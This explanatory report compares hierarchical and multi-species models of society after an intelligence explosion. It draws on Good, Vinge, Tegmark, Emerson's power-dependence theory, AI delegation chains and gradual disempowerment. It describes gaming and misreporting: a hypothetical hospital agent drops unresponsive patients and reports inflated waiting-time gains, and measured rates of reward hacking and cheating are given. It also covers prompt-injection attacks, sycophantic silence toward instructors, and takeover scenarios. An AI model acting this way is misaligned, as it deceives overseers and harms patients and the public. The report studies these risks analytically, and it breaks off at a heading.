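# Hierarchical and multi-species models of society after an intelligence explosion, and what each means for relations between humans and machines

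## What the two models are and how to compare them

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. People have written since the 1960s about what society might look like afterward, and their models fall into two broad kinds. In hierarchical models, minds are ranked, and those in higher ranks command or set limits for those in lower ones. The top rank may be humanity as a whole, a few people, or a superintelligence, meaning a machine mind far better than any human at nearly everything. In multi-species models, machines form one or more separate populations with their own interests, and no single authority commands both humans and machines. They might compete, trade, sign agreements or mostly avoid each other.

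### The intelligence explosion

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

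The argument has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to do it. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows and eventually stops.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to explain why an intelligence explosion would be fast, mainly by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection. Humans can run what-if experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments much faster still would produce another speedup of that size. Vinge also described how this might not happen. If nobody can automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires, performance will level off, leaving very powerful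 computers but no intelligence explosion. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

People now measure whether AI can automate the design of AI, and the measurements have changed forecasts. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI alone produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. By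 this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more cautious. His *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The METR figure is also hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecast a 50% chance by 2028 of a lesser milestone, "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent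 chance of "minimal AGI"* defines this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expected AI that covers the full range of human thought three to six years after that.

### Ranks and species

Good's condition that the machine be docile implies a hierarchical model, in which people ask, the machine answers, and people stay in charge. Vinge replied that a machine of that ability would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His comparison suggests a multi-species model. Humans and rabbits generally don't give each other orders. They live on the same ground with very unequal abilities and no authority above both. This would be uncomfortable for humans if they were the less able species.

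The same essay also describes hierarchies. Vinge imagines a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities. He calls this dream wonderful but doubts it would last, because rules strict enough to make such a machine safe would also make it less able than unrestricted rivals. He also pictures a hierarchy among machines, in which minds of roughly human level do chores inside much larger ones.

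A model is hierarchical if some members of the society have authority over others. Greater ability alone does not confer authority, just as a chess grandmaster has no authority over the other members of a club unless the club makes them its president. A ruler who enforces only one prohibition still has authority over everyone bound by it. Either humans or machines can hold the authority, so "hierarchical" covers both machines that obey a human government and machines that govern humans.

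In the multi-species model, "species" is a metaphor for a population of AI systems with its own interests. The systems are not biological, and the definition doesn't require them to reproduce. There may be one such population or dozens, and they may have more conflicts with each other than with people.

This report uses the two terms to sort a scattered literature, and no school of thought uses the pair as its own. Economists work on robot wages, lawyers on AI contracts, engineers on control and philosophers on moral standing, often without much reference to one another. Many of these writers would not recognise themselves under either label. Some arrangements also combine parts of both models. If humans and machines set up a common parliament in which both have votes, the parliament has authority over both, but neither kind of mind ranks above the other. This arrangement starts from separate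 populations, as in the multi-species model, and adds a shared authority from the hierarchical model to keep the peace.

Whether a society is hierarchical or multi-species is a different question from how many powers it has, though the two are easily confused. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. In a multipolar world, several agents hold significant power and none can dominate the rest. A hierarchical world can be multipolar, for example if five governments each have a strict chain of command over their own machines and none can dominate the other four. But a singleton that governs both humans and machines rules out the multi-species model, because that model has no authority over both.

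The difference between the two models also doesn't depend on whether the machines are friendly. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe two opposite outcomes in which future AIs resemble an alien civilisation far beyond humans in ability. In one, the AIs act like benevolent gods and provide unlimited abundance. In the other, which Aaronson and Barak call "Paperclipalypse", the AIs don't need humanity for their own development, and the outcome is doom. A hierarchy with people at the top can also turn out well or badly, depending on how kind those people are. Vinge recalls Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. The rule would help in either kind of society, and Vinge liked it, but he admitted that it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

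### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* lists twelve possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, summarizes each in a line or two. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation, because Tegmark did not arrange the futures by the two models. "Cyborgs" are combinations of human and machine, and "uploads" are human minds running on computers.

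| Scenario | What happens | Model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth | Hierarchical | People at the top |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this a good thing | Hierarchical | AI at the top |
| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI makes people happier, and hides so well that many doubt it exists | Hierarchical | AI at the top, out of sight |
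| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents the creation of another one and otherwise interferes as little as possible | Hierarchical | AI sets one limit for everybody |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Hierarchical | AI at the top |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights | Multi-species | Separate populations, no common commander |
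| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace with no property and a guaranteed income | Multi-species | Same, though the only machine minds are uploads |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy heirs | Multi-species | One population succeeds the other |
| Conquerors | An AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | Both | A rival population wins by seizing command |
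| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | Neither | People rank above people, with no superhuman machine to place |
| Reversion | Society goes back to a pre-technological life, in the style of the Amish | Neither | No advanced machines |
| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out by other means first | Neither | Nobody left to compare |

Some of these placements are arguable. Gatekeeper is the hardest to place. It counts as a hierarchy because no one beneath the gatekeeper can lift its one prohibition, but life might otherwise look like a mixed society of humans, cyborgs and helper robots with nobody in charge of the whole. Egalitarian utopia is a weak case of the multi-species model because uploads start out as people, and no one knows whether they would become a population with separate interests.

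Four of the five hierarchical futures have an AI at the top. Only enslaved god puts people there, and Conn notes that the results could be good or bad depending on the human controllers. For everyone else, control by a legislature would be very different from control by a handful of company founders. The multi-species futures on the list are two kinds of peaceful coexistence and one graceful exit for humans. The list omits both a long, undecided competition between humans and several machine populations and an electorate that humans and machines share.

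The scenarios also describe a society at only one moment, and one scenario can turn into another. A libertarian utopia could end with conquerors, or an enslaved god could get loose and become a zookeeper. So even if a society fits one model at a given moment, we can't tell from that how long it will.

### Power and dependence

Understanding what it would be like to live in these futures takes more than sorting them by structure. It helps to compare who has power, who depends on whom, and how much each side can decide for itself.

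Power is the ability to get one's way against another's resistance. The sociologist Richard Emerson offered a simple account of where it comes from in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Take two parties, A and B. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A controls. It falls as B's other ways of getting them improve. Dependence usually runs in both directions, so one can subtract. As the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* set it out, A's power advantage is

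P(A over B) − P(B over A) = D(B on A) − D(A on B)

The relationship is balanced when the difference is zero, however much power the two sides have over each other. Two neighbours who barely deal with each other are in balance, though neither has much power over the other. Two business partners who would each go bankrupt if the other left are also in balance, and each has great power over the other.

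By the same equation, four changes would help B if it is the weaker party: B comes to want A's goods less, B finds another source of them, A comes to place more value on what B provides, or A loses its other sources of it. Other features of the relationship, such as A's kindness, do not enter the equation.

Power and dependence need separate measures because force can give one party power over another that doesn't depend on it. A wolf has power over a sheep, for example, though the sheep needs nothing from the wolf. We could treat this as dependence by counting survival among the goods the wolf controls, and for some purposes that works. But it blurs a distinction that matters between humans and machines. A supplier with power over its customers generally needs them, which gives them some leverage in return, while someone with a gun may need nothing from the person they threaten. Dependence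 here therefore has the narrower meaning of needing something that another party controls and that has few alternative sources, and force counts as a form of power.

### Two ways to be free

Autonomy is the ability of a person, group or machine to decide its own affairs. There are two ways to judge how much autonomy each has, and they can give opposite answers.

One way to judge whether you are free is to look for interference. On this view, you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you choose. The other is to look for domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. The classic example is a slave whose master lets him do as he likes all day, every day, but only because the master happens to be in that mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) begins with the experience of having your welfare depend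 on other people's decisions, with no recourse through the law, physical strength or friends. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a political theory on the idea, called republicanism after an old tradition of thought, not the American party. The encyclopedia's current entry gives republicanism's central value as political liberty, understood as independence from arbitrary power.

The two tests can give very different results, as in Tegmark's protector god scenario. The AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, so hardly anyone would notice any interference. By the test of domination, everyone is still unfree, though most do not know it.

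Republican theorists usually give two reasons why a power can be harmful even if nobody uses it. People who live under it learn to be cautious and flatter it, and their good fortune lasts only as long as its good will. The concern about flattery is weaker for the protector god, since people cannot flatter a being they do not believe in. The concern about security remains, and it is serious when nobody could resist a change of heart. But non-domination is a very demanding standard, because it requires protection across a whole range of situations that might arise, as well as in the actual one. A superintelligence able to override anybody would dominate everybody just by existing, unless something it could not undo held it back. Someone who finds that conclusion too strong can use the first test instead, but a fair comparison of the two models has to report the results of both tests.

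Both tests also apply to machines. An AI system whose owners can retrain or delete it whenever they like is dominated in Pettit's sense, if it has any affairs of its own to decide. Whether that domination wrongs the machine depends on its moral status.

### A town with one employer

A hypothetical town of 4,000 people with one employer, a paper mill, shows how the measures fit together. A worker who loses a job at the mill has to move away and sell a house that nobody wants to buy. The mill can replace that worker from a stack of applications. Each worker depends heavily on the mill, which depends little on any one worker. This gives the mill a large power advantage, so its manager can hold down wages or change shifts without asking the workers.

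All four changes that help a weaker party are familiar in towns like this. Families can save money, so they want the next pay packet less. A new bus line to the city gives them other employers. A large order with a tight deadline makes the mill want their work more. A union takes away the mill's alternatives, because the mill can easily replace one worker but not all of them in the same week. Dependence therefore looks different when workers are counted together rather than singly, and the same will be true of people and machines.

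Now suppose the manager is decent, has never asked how anyone votes, and has not sacked anyone unfairly in twenty years. The workers suffer no interference outside their work, but they are still subject to domination, because the manager could start interfering tomorrow and they could do nothing about it. If the legislature then bans unfair dismissal and the courts enforce the ban, the manager can no longer ruin a family on a whim. The law reduces domination but not dependence, because the workers need the mill as much as before and it can still close. The bus line would reduce both for anyone able to take the city job.

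A mill is a hierarchy in which a foreman gives orders and workers carry them out. The grocer on the main street takes no orders from the mill and runs a separate business with separate interests, which is roughly the position of humans in a multi-species future. But the grocer's customers all live on mill wages, so if the mill shuts, the shop will probably fail within the year.

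## A chain of command with people at the top

A person in charge of machines may have ten thousand subordinates, too many to watch directly as a foreman watches a shift. All of them would be faster than the person, and perhaps much cleverer. Whether the person is really in charge depends on how accurately orders are passed down the chain and how much the person learns about what happened at the bottom.

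### How an order travels

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as dividing up a job, handing over authority to act and responsibility for the outcome, and judging how far to trust the recipient.

A health minister might tell a managing AI to halve the wait for hip operations within a year without making any other patients wait longer. The managing AI, which engineers call an orchestrator, splits the task into the operating-theatre timetable, staffing, implant contracts and letters to patients. It chooses an agent for each part and gives that agent the data, budget and permissions it needs. An agent with a big part may split it again among sub-agents. The agents at the bottom do the actual work, such as rewriting the timetable and sending the letters.

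Results come back by the same route. Each worker reports to the agent that gave it the job. That agent checks the report as well as it can, combines it with the others and sends up a shorter one. It also passes up any problems it can't settle. The minister ends up with one page of results and perhaps two questions.

Suppose the agent in charge of letters finds that the list shrinks fastest if hospitals drop every patient who fails to answer one letter. It was ordered to help shorten the list, and dropping these patients does that. The minister's page shows that waits have fallen by 52%.

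No agent in this example rebelled or knowingly broke a rule. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, and all of them have wide zones, a slight misunderstanding at A reaches C unquestioned. They propose that agents query orders that are permitted but ambiguous. However, a minister who has to answer every query would end up running the hospitals again.

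Another of their terms, "authority gradient", comes from aviation and means a gap in rank or experience so steep that it hinders communication. A captain may give a vague order because he overestimates what the junior officer knows, or the junior officer may notice a mistake and keep quiet. AI agents may keep quiet too, because they have a known tendency to please whoever instructs them. When a person commands cleverer machines, both failures can happen at once. The minister assumes that such an able subordinate must know what the order meant, and the subordinate doesn't correct the minister.

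### How losses build up

Suppose each layer in a chain of command carries out 95% of what the layer above it meant. About 90% of the original meaning is left after two layers, and about 77% (0.95⁵) after five. If each layer carries out 99%, about 95% is left after five layers. In general, if each layer keeps a share q of the meaning, q^L is left after L layers.

Reports can lose meaning on the way up too. If each of five reporting layers also keeps 95%, the machines both carry out and accurately report about 60% of the order (0.95¹⁰).

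This arithmetic assumes that losses at different layers are independent and that nobody checks for them. Shared blind spots would raise the average share of an order that gets through. Five layers would deliver 75% of the original order if each lost a different 5%, but 95% if they all lost the same 5%, for example because five copies of one AI model overlooked the same clause.

Checking matters a lot more. Suppose someone at each layer compares the work with the order and restores four-fifths of what was lost. Each layer then loses 1% instead of 5%, and the chain delivers 95% instead of 77%. But a checker that is another copy of the worker's AI model shares its blind spots, so it will probably miss what the worker missed and leave the loss at 5%.

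A single check at the end would in theory do about as well, because catching four-fifths of a 23% loss also leaves roughly 95%, but it comes late. By the time the minister looks into that 52%, the hospitals have dropped the patients. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade, than over disposable drafts.

The arithmetic also ignores that a mistake near the top affects far more workers than one near the bottom. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) sets out a standard formula for the size of a hierarchy, in which the number of posts at any level is the product of the numbers of subordinates per manager at all the levels above it. If a person manages ten AIs, each of those manages ten more, and so on, there are 10,000 workers four steps down. If one of the thousand lowest managers misreads an order,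 ten workers do the wrong thing, but if one of the top ten misreads it, a thousand do. Careful checking is therefore most useful near the top, where a person also has the best chance of doing it because there are only ten AIs to watch.

Flattening the chain would preserve more of each order. If each manager has a hundred subordinates, an order reaches 10,000 workers in two steps, and at 95% per step it arrives 90% intact instead of 81%. But a hundred subordinates are a lot for a human manager to oversee. How many agents a person can oversee without getting tired and missing things depends on the task and on how serious a mistake would be.

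### What the people upstairs are for

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, gives an economic explanation for why organisations have layers. It is often hard to find out who can solve a given problem, so it makes sense for production workers to learn the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Alfred Sloan described General Motors in these terms in 1924, when he ran it. He wrote that routine details never reached his office and that he worked fairly hard, but on exceptions.

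Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add machines to this model. Every job comes with a problem whose difficulty lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with all difficulties equally likely. A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of the problems. With probability 1 − z the worker gets stuck and asks a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends an amount of time h on the question, whether or not the solver turns out to know the answer. The solver has one unit of time in all, the same time a worker spends on one job. So n workers keep one solver exactly busy when

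h × n × (1 − z) = 1, which gives n = 1/(h(1 − z))

Suppose each question takes a quarter of a unit, so h = 0.25. If workers can solve 80% of their problems, they get stuck on one in five, and a solver can support 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20 workers. If they can solve 90%, the solver can support 40. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) uses the same formula in a later model, where the firm also chooses how knowledgeable its workers are.

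In the model, better machines can lower the pay of the person directing them, even when that person directs 40 machines instead of 20. A machine working alone completes a share z of its jobs, so in a competitive market its rent is also z. Under a human expert who can solve a share s of all problems, the same machine completes a share s. After paying rent on n machines, the firm has n × (s − z) left to pay the expert. An expert who can solve 95% of problems therefore earns 20 × 0.15 = 3 units with machines that can solve 80%, but 40 × 0.05 = 2 units, a third less, with machines that can solve 90%. Only someone who can solve every problem earns the same in both cases, 4 units. Once the machines can solve 95% themselves, an expert who can solve only 95% can no longer help them and earns nothing from directing them.

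### Where the model puts people

Ide and Talamàs call machines "basic" if they know roughly as much as the people who did routine work before AI arrived, and "advanced" if they know roughly as much as the people who solved the hard problems. Autonomous machines can do jobs by themselves as well as give advice, while non-autonomous machines can only give advice.

| Machines | What happens to people's work | Who gains | Who loses |
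|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and autonomous | Some routine workers become problem-solvers | The most knowledgeable, and the least knowledgeable too if the machines are good enough | People who know about as much as the machines, and the least knowledgeable if the machines are weak |
| Advanced and autonomous | Some problem-solvers go back to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable | People in between |
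| Able only to advise | The least knowledgeable turn to machines for help | The least knowledgeable, more than with autonomous machines | Some people further up; the most knowledgeable may gain or lose |

Basic machines make routine work cheap. This raises the demand for people to answer questions, so the better routine workers move up into that role. But the best experts work with the best routine workers, which are now the machines. People still doing routine work therefore take their questions to less knowledgeable colleagues than before. Ide and Talamàs point to research on investment banks, where junior analysts have been losing contact with senior partners as AI takes over the tasks they used to do together.

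Advanced machines make answers cheap, so the weaker experts lose their advantage and return to routine jobs. The people at the bottom get excellent advice from a machine above them in the chart. At the top, the best human experts have large teams of capable machines. These experts always gain in the model, provided that asking for help doesn't take too much of a solver's time.

If machines can only advise, much of the available computing power sits idle and total output is lower. But idle computing power costs nothing to rent, so advice is free, and the people who need it most keep most of the benefit. A government that restricts the autonomy of machines therefore accepts lower output in exchange for more equality.

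The evidence partly fits the model, though none of it comes from a world in which machines know more than everybody. Studies of AI assistants, for example in customer support, found that the assistants helped the least skilled workers most, as the model predicts for machines that only advise. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, job postings for entry-level office work fell and those for executives rose, as the model predicts for basic autonomous machines. For firms made up only of people, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* reports that early empirical studies supported many of the theory's main predictions.

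That case matters most after an intelligence explosion, but the main model excludes it. Ide and Talamàs keep the machines' knowledge below 1, so there are always problems that only humans can solve. When they set it at exactly 1, the most knowledgeable people lose as well. They also assume that there are more jobs worth doing than all the humans and machines can take on. If computing power outgrows the supply of jobs, everyone who knows less than the machines becomes unemployed, and the only people left in the hierarchy are those, if any, who can solve problems the machines can't.

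The model also leaves out authority. A solver that answers a worker's questions does not become the worker's boss, even if the solver is a machine. Ide and Talamàs also note that their model does not cover where jobs come from. Somebody has to decide, for example, that hip operations matter more this year than cataract operations. If people stay at the top after machines out-think them all, it will be to make decisions like that one.

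### Chains of command in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. People were plainly in charge at the start. OpenAI says it heard rumours on September 1 that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and decided to try its new internal model on all those still open. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars".

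Below the mathematicians, the agents worked more by discussion than by command. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could talk to each other. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. Then the 10,000 went to work, and after 88 hours they had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, with speeds that grow without limit. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at an ordinary pace without sleep.

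So nobody supervised the work as it was done, and nobody needed to, because another AI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one people wanted, but that takes far less reading than checking the proof. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proof as an example of work that people can delegate without trusting the worker. They write that open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or a lot of expensive human oversight. Most of what governments and companies want done, including shortening hospital waits, is much harder to check than a proof.

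Machines have also been leading more AI research, which is harder to check. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The letter-writing agent was "reward hacking", or exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public tracker of how often AI models do this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (the lowest), 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

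These rates can't be used as a layer's loss in the arithmetic for layers, because that loss is the share of an order's meaning that goes missing when one agent hands it to another. Gray Swan counts how often an agent cheats in a set of test scenarios. An agent that never cheats can still misunderstand an order, and one that cheats may do so on a small part of the job or all of it. The rates also depend heavily on the test. In CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating and was the most honest model, with the runner-up at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

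The rates do matter for large teams. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so a rate that looks small adds up. If each of 10,000 agents had one such chance and behaved as in the tests, about 80 would cheat at a rate of 0.8%, and about 410 at 4.1%. Their manager would have to find those cases among thousands of honest reports.

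A chain of command is also weak if outsiders can give orders to the agents in it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it mistakes them for real orders. iAfrica reports that within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result in the tracker, and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

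### The case for keeping people on top

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued bluntly for human command in a 2010 essay, "Robots Should Be Slaves". Bryson used "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and the argument is mainly about responsibility. People determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will learn, so people should answer for what it does. If we treat robots as persons, their makers can shift the blame onto them. We might also give machines care and money that other people need more.

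This argument doesn't require people to be cleverer than their machines, which is its great advantage after an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) likewise separates judgment from authority in software projects. Even if an AI agent is the best judge of where a decision will lead, the decision still belongs to the project's owners, because they answer for the project's costs and its obligations to users. On this view, human authority should stay where it is as machines improve, but exercising it should take less effort. People would no longer review every change to the code, only the decisions and specifications that the changes have to meet, which are short, stable and far fewer.

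That division of labour is sensible for the hospital too, but it works only if the minister's short list contains the decisions that matter. Dropping patients who miss a letter looks like an administrative detail, and an agent would have to recognise it as a decision before sending it up. If the machines draw up the list, a person can approve everything on it and still have very little say.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 as a goal for the industry. He means extremely capable AI that always serves people, within set limits, and works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. He wants to avoid systems of unlimited scope that act largely on their own. Narrower systems would be easier for people to control, since one that only diagnoses illness has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly. But someone has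 to coordinate them, and if a general AI does that, people would still have to control the general AI.

Governments have begun to take up the same cause. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham's reason is that elected governments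 serving the public should shape the future of AI.

How much control this would mean in practice is unclear. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development. If that meant a person at every layer of every chain, nobody could run 10,000 agents at once. But it could mean only that people set the goals and can stop the work, and OpenAI's mathematicians already had that much control. Countries could also agree to stay in control without knowing how to do it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

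The summit's timing is also awkward, because it is in November 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive. Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait for the summit to act. Donald Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That would also put a person at the top of the chain of command, but people would still be at the top if a few of them seized control of it for themselves.

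### Would it be servitude?

This model treats machines as tools. If some of them can be wronged, a chain of command with people at the top starts to look like servitude, because the machines work without pay and cannot leave, and their owners can retrain or delete them for refusing an order. Nobody has settled whether any machine can be wronged, but the possibility is enough to make the objection serious.

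A related worry is that commanding AIs could harm the people who do it. In The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves* (2022), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that treating AIs as slaves is toxic to people even if the AIs don't mind, because people who mistreat AIs will also mistreat people. He compares them to people who mistreat animals, which is suggestive but thin evidence, and it counts against cruelty more than against command. Kelly expects many AIs to be like pets or working animals, with limited autonomy, and mentions the roboticist Kate Darling's argument that we already have laws and customs for animals that people own. A hierarchy can therefore leave the people at the top in charge and still limit what they may do to those below, just as a sheepdog's owner may give it orders or sell it but may not beat it.

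Bryson answers the servitude objection by arguing that we should not build machines that can be wronged. She agrees that owning such a being would be wrong, and concludes that designers have an obligation not to create one. They don't have to make a robot that suffers, or one whose destruction would be a loss. They could back up its memory constantly, so that nobody in a burning house would hesitate to save a person instead of the robot. Suleyman made a similar argument in an August 2025 essay, which urged companies to build AI for people and to avoid making it seem like a person.

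This advice to designers is hard to fault, and following it would remove the objection. But designers would have to know which features make a machine capable of being wronged, and people don't agree on that. Companies also train their systems instead of choosing each feature, so they could build such a machine by accident. Once it exists, advice not to build it doesn't help anyone decide how to treat it.

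Designers might try to avoid this problem by building machines that enjoy serving. Such a machine would be free by the test of interference, because it would never want to leave and so nobody would be frustrating its wishes. But by the test of domination it would be like a slave with a kind master, and someone would also have chosen its wishes to suit that master. Anyone troubled by this will want machines to have protections that their owners can't cancel, and the owners would then no longer have final authority in some matters.

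### Who gives the orders and who needs whom

When the chain works, power belongs to whoever can give the first order and stop the machines, a much smaller group than people in general. Researchers who rent AI from a large company can give it orders, but it runs on somebody else's computers. According to Axios, the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof centred on whether researchers can trust the big labs enough to use their tools for unpublished discoveries. Many other people will take orders within the hierarchy. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, either a human or an AI can fill any post. Ride-hailing and delivery software, controlled by other people, already assigns jobs to human workers and sets their targets. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

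The people at the top set the machines' goals, and the machines decide how to pursue them, which in a long chain covers nearly all the decisions anyone makes. The machines have this freedom only as long as their owners allow it, so by the test of domination they have no autonomy. The owners may not be much better off by that test. If the machines are far more capable than people and obey only because of how their training turned out, the owners live under a power that could override them, and their position is secure only as long as the training keeps working.

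People in this arrangement need the machines more and more. People can replace any one of 10,000 agents instantly, but if all 10,000 run on the same AI model and the model is the problem, they need a second supplier or human workers who still remember how to do the job. Meanwhile, the machines need people less and less. In the knowledge hierarchy, they need a human only for the problems they can't solve, which are one in five at first, then one in ten, and after an intelligence explosion perhaps none. By Emerson's equation, that steadily shifts the advantage towards the machines. People would then stay at the top of the chain only because the machines still obey or because people can still switch them off.

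## How most people could lose power while humans remain in charge

A chain of command can have a person at the top and still leave nearly everybody else without influence. If the machines understand their orders, report honestly and never rebel, whoever commands them can get things done without other people's cooperation. Rulers have always needed that cooperation, and much of what ordinary people have won from them depended on it.

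### What rulers have needed people for

One explanation of how states began is that bandits became rulers. Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, describes "specialists in violence" who can either rob producers or protect them in exchange for regular payments. Unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything and leaves, a stationary bandit takes part of each harvest and keeps other bandits away, so the farmers have a reason to plant again. Whether bandits settle down depends on how much they value steady revenue over a single raid, how patient they are, and how well armed they are compared with the farmers and other bandits.

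The ruler in this story protects the farmers without caring about them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about modern states. Voters can steer a government openly, but a government also serves its people because it can't run without them. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Dictatorships had these reasons too, and in South Korea and Taiwan their investment in education and the rule of law helped bring democracy roughly two generations later.

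| Role | What people can do while rulers need them | What changes when machines fill the role |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike, emigrate or hold out for better pay | Nobody earns a return from training them or keeping them healthy |
| Taxpayers | Demand a say in return for their money | Revenue comes from the few companies that own the machines |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while a government falls | Orders go to machines that carry them out |
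| Officials | Delay an unlawful order, leak it or refuse it | Software applies the order everywhere at once |

Each of these changes makes rulers depend less on their people, so by Emerson's equation it reduces the people's power over their rulers. The people may still need their rulers as much as before.

Machines won't necessarily fill all four roles at the same time, and the order matters. A government that has automated its offices but still relies on human police can't ignore the officers' families and neighbours. If the army is automated first, people lose their last resort while they still have jobs and pay taxes.

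### A coup with few accomplices

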